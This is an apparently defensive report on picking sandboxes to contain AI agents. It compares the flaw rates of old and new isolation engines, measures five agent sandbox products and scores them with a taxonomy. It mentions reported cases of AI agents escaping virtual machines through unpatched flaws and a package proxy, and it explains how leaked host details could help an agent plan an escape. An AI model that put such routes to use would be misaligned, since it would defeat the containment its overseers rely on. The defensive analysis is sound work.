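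A memory-safe language doesn't stop a program from opening the wrong file or giving the wrong person permission. Shi and colleagues were able to classify 71 of the OpenBSD flaws by type. Of these, 13 were buffer overflows, which Rust or Go would mostly have prevented or turned into a crash. Another 12 involved access control, authentication or cryptography, where the language would have made little difference. The largest group was 18 numeric errors. The language's effect on these is harder to judge, because a wrong calculation is most dangerous when the program uses the result to read or write memory.

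The errors that memory safety doesn't prevent are often the ones that matter in a sandbox. runc, which had three escape flaws in November 2025, is written in Go, but crun, written in C, and youki, written in Rust, needed fixes for similar flaws. Memory safety also didn't prevent gVisor's predictable random numbers or the symbolic-link error in Firecracker's jailer.

Virtual machine monitors also can't easily get the full benefit of Rust's protection. A monitor has to read and write the guest's memory, and it passes memory addresses to the host's kernel, whose use of them the compiler can't check. The memory errors already described in Cloud Hypervisor and Firecracker were both in Rust programs. One such flaw in Firecracker's 85,000 lines is about 12 per million lines, some 60 times Google's figure for Android. One flaw is too few to give a reliable rate, but it is reason enough not to apply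 Google's figure to a virtual machine monitor.

Rust programmers must mark as "unsafe" the parts of a program where the compiler can't check every use of memory. About 4 per cent of Android's Rust code is marked this way. A buyer can search a new engine's source code for these parts, find out what share of the device code they make up, and ask who reviewed them.

### A large old C program and a small new Rust program

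These results suggest a way to compare age, size and language. Suppose a team is choosing between two programs that do the same job.

- The C program has 500,000 lines, all ten years old.
- The Rust program has 50,000 lines, all new.
- New C code has 100 vulnerabilities per million lines, which lies between the OpenBSD and Android figures.
- Of those, 70 are memory errors, in line with the 70 per cent that Google calls the industry norm, and 30 are other errors.
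- Rust removes practically all the memory errors and none of the others.
- Flaws have an average lifetime of 4.1 years, and the agent can reach the same share of each program.

The C program started with 50 vulnerabilities. After ten years, 8.8 per cent of them remain, or about 4.4. The new Rust program has 1.5, all of them errors that Rust can't prevent. The new program has fewer vulnerabilities under these assumptions, but different assumptions could change the result.

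| Change to the assumptions | Flaws left in the C program | Flaws in the Rust program |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| The Rust program also has 500,000 lines | 4.4 | 15 |
| The Rust developers make twice as many other errors | 4.4 | 3 |
| Developers have just rewritten a tenth of the C program | 9 | 1.5 |
| Ageing has removed only 68 per cent of the flaws, as in OpenBSD | 16 | 1.5 |

In the first row, ten years of ageing reduce the C program's flaws by a factor of eleven. Rust reduces the new program's flaws by a factor of only about three, because it does not prevent every kind of error. The new program still has fewer flaws because it is a tenth of the size, but if it grew beyond about 146,000 lines, the old C program would have fewer. A new program that copies every feature of the old one therefore loses most of its advantage, so a team should check the developers' plans as well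 as the program's present size.

Many of the established engines are already written in memory-safe languages, so a new one can't rely on its language for an advantage over them. If both programs in the example were in Rust, the new one would have to be less than about an eleventh of the size of the old one to have fewer flaws. Firecracker is about eight years old and has 85,000 lines. If none of those lines had changed in that time, a new Rust monitor would need fewer than about 12,000 lines to have fewer flaws by this calculation. The real threshold is higher because Firecracker's developers have changed a lot of the code.

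Like the earlier estimate of latent flaws, the example doesn't account for what each flaw would let an agent do, so a team can use it to decide which assumption to check first but not to predict escapes.

### How AI changes the comparison

The lifetimes above reflect how fast people used to find flaws. AI models can search much faster, and they have already helped find flaws in established software, such as PwnEscape in the Linux kernel and previously unknown ones in Artifactory.

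Suppose an old program still has 100 undiscovered vulnerabilities. At the average rate in the study by Alexopoulos and colleagues, people would find about 22 of them in a year. If AI tripled that rate, they would find about 52, and if it multiplied the rate by ten, about 91. The program could improve more in two years than it did in the previous ten if maintainers or friendly researchers find the vulnerabilities. If attackers find them, users will have trusted the program too much because of its long quiet record.

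Faster searching for vulnerabilities therefore makes the maintainers more important when a team chooses established software. They may have to handle several times as many reports as before, and the team will have to install the fixes. A widely used project such as Linux will probably attract many of the searches by friendly researchers, since its users include companies that can pay for them. An attacker's model can search an old utility with one maintainer just as easily, but the utility may have nobody to check friendly researchers' reports and fix the flaws.

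New software also loses some protection. If the quiet period after a release comes from attackers' unfamiliarity with the code, it should shrink when a model can study a new program in hours. An obscure sandbox with 20 users was hardly worth a month of an expert's time, but it may soon be worth a few dollars of computing, particularly to an agent that is already inside it and has hours to work. On the other hand, a small program takes less computing to search completely. Its developers can run the same models on every change before they release it, and a buyer can ask whether they do and what they do with the results.

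AI also makes it much easier to write a new sandbox. The studies of ageing used code written before AI coding was common, so they don't show whether AI-written code has more flaws per line. Even if a model is as careful as a person, it can write code faster than people can review it. At the published review rates, 5,000 lines written overnight would take a reviewer 10 to 25 hours to read. If nobody reads them, an agent may be the only one to have examined the code that confines agents.

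Frequent rewriting by AI also removes the benefit of age. If a model reorganises a stable file to make it tidier, the new lines have not been through the use and attacks that tested the old ones. The same happens when users have a coding agent customise their own copies of a program such as NanoClaw.

A team can accept AI-written code in a sandbox if the developers can name the person who reviewed each change to the boundary, and if automated tests check what the sandbox refuses as well as what it allows. Memory-safe languages are particularly useful here because the compiler applies its checks to every line, whether a person or a model wrote it. But the compiler won't catch a rule that permits access to the wrong folder.

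### New sandboxes on old mechanisms

Most new agent sandboxes rely on an old mechanism for the isolation itself, so the choice is often not strictly between old and new software. The software company VirtusLab compared 19 tools for confining coding agents on a programmer's own machine. Five use operating-system mechanisms such as bubblewrap, Landlock and the macOS command sandbox-exec, eight use containers, and five use virtual machines. The remaining one only intercepts commands, and VirtusLab doesn't count it as a sandbox.

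The new part controls which folders the agent can see, filters its network traffic, passes secrets to it and collects its work. Three of the tools use bubblewrap on Linux, but their new parts give the agent different access to the programmer's files.

| Tool | What the agent can read by default |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime | Everything, except paths that the user chooses to block |
| scode | Everything except more than 35 sensitive paths, such as those that hold credentials |
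| sandbox-run | The project and system files, with a substitute home directory |

Bubblewrap starts with an empty filesystem, but Anthropic's tool allows reading by default, presumably because programs on a developer's machine need files from many places. A user who knows bubblewrap's reputation might therefore wrongly assume that the new tool hides private keys. The tool does deny writing by default and restrict the network to an allowlist, so a stolen key would be hard to send out. sandbox-run has the opposite weakness, because it hides the home directory but leaves the network open.

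VirtusLab argues that simple tools built on well-understood, widely audited mechanisms leave users with less to trust than tools with more features. This is true of the tool's own code, but even a 500-line tool that calls bubblewrap depends on the whole Linux kernel. VirtusLab also notes that some container tools put their settings for shared folders and networks in program code rather than in a file that users can read, which makes even a familiar mechanism hard to inspect.

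The failures described in earlier sections help to show which layer tends to break.

| Failure | What went wrong | Layer at fault |
|---|---|---|
| NanoClaw's three flaws | The host program mishandled paths and symbolic links, and did not check who could approve an action | New |
| Daytona's default installation | A fixed setting turned off protections that runc supports | New |
| Vercel Sandbox's network filter | A certificate check could carry data to a forbidden server | New |
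| Pillar's series of escapes | A trusted program on the host ran a file that the agent had written | Neither, because the gap was outside both |
| runc's three flaws of November 2025 | runc could apply its powers to the wrong file | Old |
| PwnEscape | The host kernel's networking code was faulty | Old |

The six cases are not a random sample, so the count can't show which layer fails more often, but the kinds of error are more informative. The new layers failed through errors in paths, permissions and settings. None of these were memory errors, so a new sandbox written in Rust could easily have had the same flaws. The old layers' failures were more complex and could give an attacker control of the host rather than access to some of its files.

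Flaws in a new tool and flaws in the host's kernel are also repaired differently. The tool's developers can fix a wrong path in their own code, and the team installs an ordinary update, but those developers can do little about a kernel flaw. When a product has a vulnerability, the team should therefore find out which layer failed before judging the response. The product's developers deserve credit for a quick fix to the new layer, but a quick kernel fix is due more to the Linux developers and whoever runs the hosts.

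### Adding a new layer to an old one

A team can also use both, for example by running a new sandbox inside a virtual machine that it already trusts. The benefit depends on whether the same event can defeat both layers.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that over a year an agent has a 2 per cent chance of breaking through the old layer and a 10 per cent chance of breaking through the new one. If the agent has to break both to escape, and breaking one does not affect its chance of breaking the other, the chance of an escape is 2 per cent of 10 per cent, or 0.2 per cent. Adding the new layer therefore makes an escape ten times less likely than with the old layer alone, even though the new layer is five times more likely to be broken.

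Now suppose that both layers rely on the host's kernel, as they would if the team ran a bubblewrap sandbox inside an ordinary container, and that the agent has a 1 per cent chance of finding a kernel flaw that defeats both. This chance is part of each layer's total, so the old layer has about a 1 per cent chance of failing for its own reasons and the new one about 9 per cent. The chance that both fail separately is about 0.09 per cent, and adding the shared flaw brings the total to about 1.1 per cent. The second layer has roughly halved the risk instead of cutting it to a tenth. Making the new layer stronger would hardly help, because almost all the remaining risk comes from the kernel.

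| Arrangement | Chance of an escape in a year |
|---|---|
| Old layer alone | 2% |
| Both layers, with independent failures | 0.2% |
| Both layers, with a 1% chance of a shared kernel flaw | 1.1% |
| Both layers, with a 0.1% chance of a shared flaw | 0.3% |
| Independent layers, but the new one adds a 3% chance of a direct route to the host | 3.2% |

The fourth row is closer to a new sandbox inside a virtual machine. The sandbox relies on the guest's kernel, so a flaw there breaks the sandbox but leaves the agent inside the virtual machine. A single flaw would defeat both layers only if it let the agent reach the host's kernel through the few routes the virtual machine leaves open. PwnEscape was a flaw of that sort, so the chance is small but not zero.

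In the last row, the extra layer makes things worse. This can happen when the new sandbox includes a program that runs on the host with broad privileges and reads files or messages from the agent. An attacker who takes over that program doesn't need to break the virtual machine. NanoClaw's flaws were in a program of this kind. The team should put as much of the new software as possible inside the old boundary, and run whatever must stay on the host under an account with very few privileges.

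Two layers can both fail even when they share no code. A model skilled enough to break one sandbox is more likely than average to be able to break another. An administrator may make the same mistake when configuring both layers, or give them the same network allowlist. The chance that two well-separated layers both fail is therefore probably higher than multiplying their separate chances of failure suggests. Layers that do different jobs are less likely to fail for the same reason. For example, OpenAI's network controls still blocked a direct connection to the internet after agents had taken over a virtual machine.

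### Conditions that favour each choice

Established software is the better choice for the outer boundary when a large operator has used it against hostile code for years and the parts that the agent can reach have changed little. Its maintainers must also be able to handle a surge of reports from AI-assisted searches, and the team must install their fixes promptly. Without those two conditions, the software's age may be a disadvantage, because attackers will have had years to study flaws that remain unfixed on the team's machines. A team should be more cautious about using an old program for a new purpose, because years of running trusted code on developers' machines don't show how well it will contain an agent that tries to escape.

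There is a good case for a new engine when the established one exposes far more than the job requires. If the only established option is a large C program that emulates dozens of devices, a new engine a tenth of its size with two devices and few unsafe blocks may well be safer from the start. The case is much weaker if the established engine is small and already written in Rust or Go. The new engine should also have tests for paths, permissions and default settings, since its language won't catch errors in them.

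For the team with the overnight coding agent, it makes sense to run the agent in an established microVM or userspace kernel, with a newer sandbox inside if it offers something useful. The newer sandbox can limit which folders the agent changes and keep a convenient record of its work, and a mistake in it would expose only what the team has put inside the outer layer. The proxy that holds the agent's credentials has to stay outside that layer and may also be new software, so the team's week of reading is best spent on the proxy's code.

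## Comparing five sandbox products on the criteria

A team can still get an established engine in an old version or with its protections switched off. Andronchik and Lokhmakov measured such differences among five products for running AI agents' code: arrakis, E2B, microsandbox, gVisor and Daytona.

### How the study compared the products

The tests ran in May 2026 on one rented server with Linux 6.8. Every sandbox was created with its default settings, so the results show what a team gets without changing them. Arrakis, E2B and microsandbox put the agent in a microVM. gVisor is both an engine and a product, and Daytona starts runc containers.

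The researchers measured six things. They probed running sandboxes to see how much of the host's kernel the engine can use, which details of the host the agent can read, and which further Linux protections a user can add. They used public records to find the engine's CVEs over 24 months, how long fixes take to reach the product, and what fuzzing the engine's developers do in public. They assumed that one organisation runs hostile code on its own machines. They left out attacks between customers and attacks on the software that manages the sandboxes, so their results are a poor guide to hosted services.

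| | arrakis | E2B, self-hosted | microsandbox | gVisor | Daytona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine | Cloud Hypervisor | Firecracker | libkrun | gVisor | runc |
| System calls that the engine's filter allows | Not known; filter on 32 of 33 threads | 55 | No filter | 84 | No filter |
| Host details leaked, out of 28 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Protections a user can't add, out of 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
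| Engine CVEs in 24 months | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Public fuzzing of the engine | Harnesses, but no scheduled runs | None | None | Continuous | Two harnesses in OSS-Fuzz |
| Time on the same engine version | At least 471 days | 399 days | 1 to 3 months | No lag | Current, through Docker |

To count leaks, the researchers read 28 facts about the machine from inside each sandbox, such as the processor model, and compared them with the host's. Daytona revealed ten. An agent choosing an attack could use the kernel version and the revision of the processor's microcode (its built-in software) to infer which known flaws the host still has. It could also learn from the serial numbers of the host's disks that two of its sandboxes share a machine. Daytona reveals most of the ten because it shares the host's kernel, so no single setting would remove them. Arrakis revealed only the processor model, because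 of a default that users can change. gVisor revealed the host's total memory and model name because the Sentry doesn't imitate the files that contain them.

The row on protections covers seven Linux features, including seccomp and AppArmor, that can restrict the engine's own process. Daytona users can't add five of them without editing its source code. Daytona's "privileged" setting blocks four, and the fifth is a limit on the number of processes. Users can cap processor time, memory and storage but can't set this limit, so a runaway script could fill the host with processes. The researchers think two added lines of code would let users set it.

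The zeros in that row are less certain than they look. Andronchik and Lokhmakov concluded from the source code that users could add the missing protections to the microVM products, but didn't test this. They think some combinations may fail, because a microVM engine needs KVM access, which user namespaces can block.

### Why two products kept old engines

The products differed more in patch lag than on any other measure. The engines' developers released almost every fix on or before the day they disclosed the flaw, so nearly all of the lag came from the products.

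Arrakis's installation script specifies a fixed version of Cloud Hypervisor, which must be updated by hand. On 21 May 2026 the script still specified version 44.0, set on 4 February 2025, although Cloud Hypervisor's developers had published 12 newer releases. AI Engineer (2025), the site of a conference where arrakis's creator spoke, describes him as its solo founder and developer. ecosyste.ms' *Arrakis*, a January 2026 record of the project's public repository, dates the last code change to 2 June 2025 and shows that one software catalogue lists arrakis under "Legacy & Inactive Projects". Work on arrakis had apparently stopped about four months after the version number was last changed.

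In E2B's self-hosted version, a default setting in the program that starts virtual machines determines which build of Firecracker they use. According to Andronchik and Lokhmakov, that setting had specified the same build of version 1.14.1 for 399 days. E2B published two newer builds in May 2026, but the default didn't use either, and at least one of them only fixed a fault in saving and restoring virtual machines. A team that saw the new builds could easily assume it was getting security fixes.

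The figure of 399 days is doubtful. It implies the setting dates from April 2025, but Firecracker's developers released version 1.12 in May 2025, so version 1.14.1 can't have existed in April. The researchers may have used the date of an earlier edit to the same line. Their more important finding doesn't depend on that date. Firecracker's developers fixed the PCI flaw in version 1.14.4 on 7 April 2026, and 44 days later E2B's default was still 1.14.1.

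Daytona has the weakest kind of boundary of the five, but its copy of runc was up to date. That copy comes from Docker, which the standard installation requires, and Docker's packages contained runc 1.3.5, with fixes for all four of runc's recent flaws. Andronchik and Lokhmakov at first wrongly assumed that users would install runc from Ubuntu's archive, where Ubuntu had declined to repair three of the flaws in its standard package for version 24.04. They corrected the result after reading Daytona's installation guide. A team should check where its own copy of an engine comes from. If it uses Daytona, it also has to keep updating Docker, since nothing in the study suggests that an old installation updates automatically.

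An engine's age doesn't show how long a product has been exposed to a known flaw. Arrakis hadn't updated its copy of Cloud Hypervisor for 471 days, but the older of the two recent fixes it lacked had been out for only 90 days. That fix concerned disk images that could expose data on the host. The other fix, for a more dangerous flaw in the virtual disk code, had been out for a week. Even a version from last month may lack an urgent fix, though a two-year-old one may have no serious known flaws. The team should therefore record when the product last updated each engine and when the oldest missing security fix came out.

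### libkrun's empty record

Of the five engines, only libkrun had no published CVEs, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov found little other evidence to judge it by. They searched its code for "fuzz" and found five matches, all in the names of variables for graphical displays. They therefore marked its CVE record as unmeasured.

Firecracker had two CVEs in 85,000 lines of code over the 24 months. At the same rate, a rough estimate for libkrun's 72,000 lines is 1.7. If people find flaws independently of one another, a program with that expected number would still have none about 18 per cent of the time. Having no CVEs would therefore be only weak evidence that libkrun's code is better, even if it had received as much attention as Firecracker. It has probably received less, since Firecracker has about 16 times as many stars on GitHub.

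The researchers overstate their case when they call libkrun's position the riskiest of the five. They also describe its risk as unmeasured rather than high or low, and missing evidence can't support a ranking. The lack of evidence should make a team less confident in microsandbox, but it doesn't count as a known flaw.

Microsandbox's maintainers adopt a new version of libkrun every one to three months, which is a good habit. Nobody can yet say how quickly they would deliver an urgent fix, because there has been no public security fix to deliver. Regular public fuzzing, an outside audit, or a first serious CVE that the maintainers handled well would give a team something to judge.

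### Weak points in the measurements

The researchers also chose 14 kernel features that past attacks have used and counted how many an agent could reach. gVisor scored 5, E2B 7, microsandbox and Daytona 11 each, and arrakis 12. They present these scores, which are easy to misunderstand, as a measure of how exposed the host is.

However, the probe ran inside the sandbox, so it tested whichever kernel handles the agent's system calls. That is the host's kernel in Daytona, the Sentry in gVisor, and the guest's own kernel in the three microVM products. Microsandbox and Daytona have the same score, but a flaw in one of those 11 features could give an agent control of the host in Daytona, whereas in microsandbox it could give control of only the guest's kernel.

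The researchers' explanation of E2B's score has the same problem. They credit Firecracker's filter of 55 system calls, but that filter restricts Firecracker's own process on the host, so it can't have limited a probe that ran in the guest. The settings of E2B's guest kernel and the permissions of its default user are more likely causes.

One of arrakis's 12 features, access to KVM, does matter to the host, and it is a much better guide to the risk than the total of 12. The Januscape flaw became public two months after the study, and at that point an agent could probably have reached it on any unpatched Intel or AMD server running arrakis with its default settings.

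Another of the study's tests gives a better idea of the host's exposure by counting the different system calls each engine made on the host while the sandbox loaded some Python data-analysis libraries 100 times. Cloud Hypervisor made 8, Firecracker 13, libkrun 25, gVisor's Sentry 41 and the runc container 62. These figures describe ordinary use. An agent that took over an engine could make any call the engine's filter allows, so the filter limits of 55 calls for Firecracker and 84 for gVisor are better guides to the worst case. For libkrun, the lack of any filter matters more than the 25 calls it normally makes.

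The fuzzing results also need checking, because a project's own repository may not show all of its public fuzzing. The scripts that enrol a project in OSS-Fuzz are in a separate repository that Google runs. Andronchik and Lokhmakov report that Firecracker isn't listed there, but they don't report the same check for Cloud Hypervisor. They evidently believed it was absent, since they recommend that the project apply to OSS-Fuzz, but their evidence is that its automated checks only compile the harnesses. If OSS-Fuzz already runs those harnesses, Cloud Hypervisor deserves a better result. A team can settle this in a minute by looking for Cloud Hypervisor in OSS-Fuzz's public list of projects.

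The researchers expected to find public fuzzing for Firecracker but found only a build option that makes its behaviour more predictable for outside fuzzers. They think AWS probably fuzzes it internally, so "None" in the table means only that outsiders can't see any fuzzing.

The entries on engine versions go out of date fastest, because a single edit by E2B could change its result. Daytona's result may already describe only part of the product, because Beam, a competitor, reports that Daytona now also offers virtual machines, which would need their own tests. A team can get current results by running the study's public test code on its own installation. It would have to look up the engine's version separately, because the study took that information from public records.

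The study also covers little of how each product is set up. It is the first of two parts, and the second is to cover default settings, images, network controls, secrets and the interface for sending commands. These matter in Arrakis, for example, because its instructions give a fixed password for logging in to sandboxes over the network, and the sandboxes on one host share a virtual network. However good the engine is, a team running several agents would need to change the password and check whether one agent can log in to another's sandbox. None of the study's six measures covers the route through a package proxy that OpenAI's agents took in July 2026.

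### A taxonomy that does give scores

Andronchik and Lokhmakov refuse to combine their results into a ranking, because strength in one area can't make up for weakness in another. They judge each product separately on four questions: how well it resists escape, how much it reveals about the host, whether users can add protections, and whether fixes arrive. No product passed all four without reservations. Microsandbox had three clear passes and gVisor two, so a simple count would have put microsandbox first, even though evidence is missing for microsandbox's verdict on escape, the most important of the four.

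The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy takes the opposite approach and gives each product a set of scores. Its creator, georgebuilds, announced it in *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, which describes seven layers: isolation from the host, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over the agent's actions, and logging. Each layer gets a score from 0 to 4 for strength and another from 0 to 3 for how finely a user can adjust it. aliathiullah's *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)* reproduces the scoring manual, which defines the strength scores roughly as follows:

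| Strength | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing enforces a limit | Unrestricted internet access |
| 1 | The agent's programs can ignore the limit | A proxy setting that a program may bypass |
| 2 | Other software enforces the limit, and an operator can change it | A basic container |
| 3 | The operating system enforces the limit, and nobody can loosen it during the session | Landlock or seccomp |
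| 4 | Hardware enforces the separation, or the protected thing isn't in the sandbox at all | A microVM, or a sandbox with no network device |

E2B scores 4 each for isolation, resource limits and files, 2 for network, and 1 each for credentials and logging. It has no score for control over actions. The credentials score is low because E2B passes secrets to the sandbox in a form the agent can read. Under the taxonomy's rules, a product protects against data theft only if it scores at least 2 each for files, network and credentials, so E2B fails despite its strong isolation.

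The author recommends combining products to fill such gaps and taking the higher score for each layer. Adding a tool called Warden to E2B raises the credentials score to 2, and the combination then passes the data theft rule. But under this method a second product can never lower a score, even if it opens a new route to the host.

The scale also grades only the type of mechanism, so a product's CVEs, fuzzing and patch lag don't affect its score. The manual gives every microVM a 4 for isolation, so arrakis, which has an unpatched escape flaw, would score the same as an up-to-date copy of Firecracker. A container with a seccomp filter gets a 3, the same as gVisor, although the container exposes far more of the host's kernel.

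Even an accurate score can give false reassurance. The chief executive of Coder, writing in TechRadar, gave OpenAI's network boundary a 2 after the July incident. That score would have satisfied the network part of the data theft rule, but the agents got through. He also found that the taxonomy has no layer for responding when containment fails, such as by stopping the agent and cancelling its credentials. Its logging layer doesn't measure how quickly a warning reaches a person.

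He adds that the project inferred nearly all of its 26 product scores from documentation. The manual calls such scores preliminary and warns against treating them as a security audit. The project includes a test program that a team can use to check a score on its own installation. The taxonomy is most useful as a list of protections to ask about, while the five-product study gives better evidence of how far to trust the isolation layer.

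### A coding agent on a laptop

Suppose a developer wants to run a coding agent on the laptop that also holds her login keys and other projects. The main dangers are that the agent will make a careless mistake or follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a project. She needs software that runs on her laptop, prevents the agent from accessing her keys and takes little effort to maintain.

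| Product | What decides the matter | Verdict | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| arrakis | Known flaws without fixes, and apparently no active maintainer | Reject | A new maintainer and a current engine |
| E2B, self-hosted | Firecracker needs Linux, and the default version lacked a security fix | Reject | A Linux laptop and a current engine |
| microsandbox | Little evidence about libkrun | Choose on a Mac, with less confidence | An escape flaw that the maintainers leave unrepaired |
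| gVisor | Needs Linux, and some programs don't work in it | Choose on Linux | The project's tests fail in gVisor |
| Daytona | Privileged containers that share a kernel | Reject | A local version that uses virtual machines |

A developer on a Mac has few choices. *AI Sandboxes*, a personal blog post by pixeljets, explains that libkrun works with macOS's virtualization software as well as with KVM, and gives each sandbox its own kernel. Arrakis and Firecracker need Linux with KVM. Daytona's containers can run on a Mac because Docker puts them inside a Linux virtual machine, but the developer would then rely on that virtual machine, which Andronchik and Lokhmakov didn't test.

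libkrun's empty record lowers confidence in microsandbox without ruling it out, because of the attacker she has to worry about. Someone who plants instructions in a public project usually wants keys that the agent can already read. If she shares only the project folder with the virtual machine, the attacker needs a new flaw in libkrun to reach her keys, and few would spend one on a single laptop. An escape would still be serious, since libkrun would normally run under her own account and could read whatever she can. She should keep keys to important production systems off the laptop. The study's findings about libkrun's missing filter and wide privileges concern Linux, so they don't show how well macOS would limit the damage.

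On a Linux laptop, gVisor is the better choice because outsiders can see how its developers test it and it has had no recent flaws that let programs escape. Some software may not work in it, though, because it rejects some newer system calls, including io_uring, which is used for fast disk and network access. The developer should therefore run the project's full test suite in gVisor before choosing it.

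Either way, her settings will probably matter more than the engine. Neither sandbox by itself stops the agent from leaving a malicious settings file in the project, so she should give the agent read-only access to the configuration files that NVIDIA says to protect. If the product can't do that, she can give the agent a copy of the project and review every changed file before copying it back.

A developer who finds a virtual machine too inconvenient could use the sandbox built into her coding tool. The taxonomy's author gives Claude Code's local sandbox 3 for isolation but only 1 for credentials. She would herself have to block the agent from reading her keys, and the agent's commands would share her laptop's kernel. The built-in sandbox is a reasonable choice for projects she trusts, and using it is much better than turning off a stronger one because it gets in the way.

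### A model that may look for a way out

Now suppose an organisation is testing a new model's ability to attack software, with some of the model's safeguards off. The model may spend hours searching for a way out of the sandbox, and it may find flaws that nobody has reported. The organisation can afford specialist staff and dedicated machines.

A missing fix matters much more here, because the model may already have learned about the flaw from public reports. Fame Systems reports that an AI agent escaped from an ordinary virtual machine partly through known, unpatched flaws in the test system, including one in KVM.

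| Product | What decides the matter | Verdict | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| arrakis | A known escape flaw, and access to the host's KVM | Reject | A current engine, no access to KVM and an active maintainer |
| E2B, hosted | The customer can't see the engine's version | Reject | A dedicated host, the version and its patch dates, and written permission for the tests |
| E2B, self-hosted | A known flaw without a fix in the default version | Reject as installed | A current version of Firecracker |
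| microsandbox | Little evidence about libkrun, and no filter around it | Too uncertain as the main boundary | Public fuzzing, an outside audit and a filter |
| gVisor | No virtual machine of its own | Use inside a virtual machine | An unrepaired escape flaw, or a successful escape in a trial |
| Daytona | A shared kernel and privileged containers | Reject | Good test results for its virtual machines |

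gVisor inside a microVM that runs a current version of Firecracker is the best-supported choice. Andronchik and Lokhmakov gave gVisor their only clear pass for resisting escape, but the UK's National Cyber Security Centre regards a virtual machine as the minimum for this kind of work. The combination also fills a gap in the study's results. None of its microVM engines had continuous public fuzzing that the researchers could find, and gVisor, which does, isn't a virtual machine. A model would first need a flaw in the Sentry, and then another in Firecracker or in the parts of the host's kernel that the virtual machine can reach.

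gVisor has also been through some of the hostile use that makes an engine mature. Anthropic runs the code that Claude writes on claude.ai in gVisor containers on isolated infrastructure, mainly to protect that infrastructure and keep customers apart. This is encouraging, but it is a less severe test than a model with reduced safeguards and a large budget. The organisation shouldn't treat it as proof that gVisor would hold by itself.

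The organisation can run Firecracker directly or put a newer version into its own copy of E2B, in which case it must check that E2B's changes to Firecracker still work. It should run Firecracker with its jailer and turn off nested virtualization, which gVisor doesn't need in its standard mode. Where the tests allow, it should install all the packages beforehand and give the virtual machine no network device. That would score a 4 on the taxonomy and make host networking flaws such as PwnEscape much harder to exploit.

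Some tests would need a different design. Beam lists no GPU option for E2B and says that most sandboxes with GPUs do without a microVM. An organisation whose tests need a GPU would therefore have to find another virtual machine and assess it from scratch, including the GPU driver. gVisor might also block a system call that a test depends on. The organisation could then run that test in the microVM alone, but this would leave one main boundary, and it should use a separate machine for each test.

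If a microVM engine gained continuous public fuzzing, a recent outside audit and several years without an unrepaired escape flaw, the organisation might reasonably simplify the design by dropping gVisor, which would leave it less software to keep up to date. If there is even one escape through gVisor in a controlled trial, the organisation should stop the tests until it understands the flaw. It should do so even if the outer virtual machine held, because every later run would depend on that one remaining boundary.
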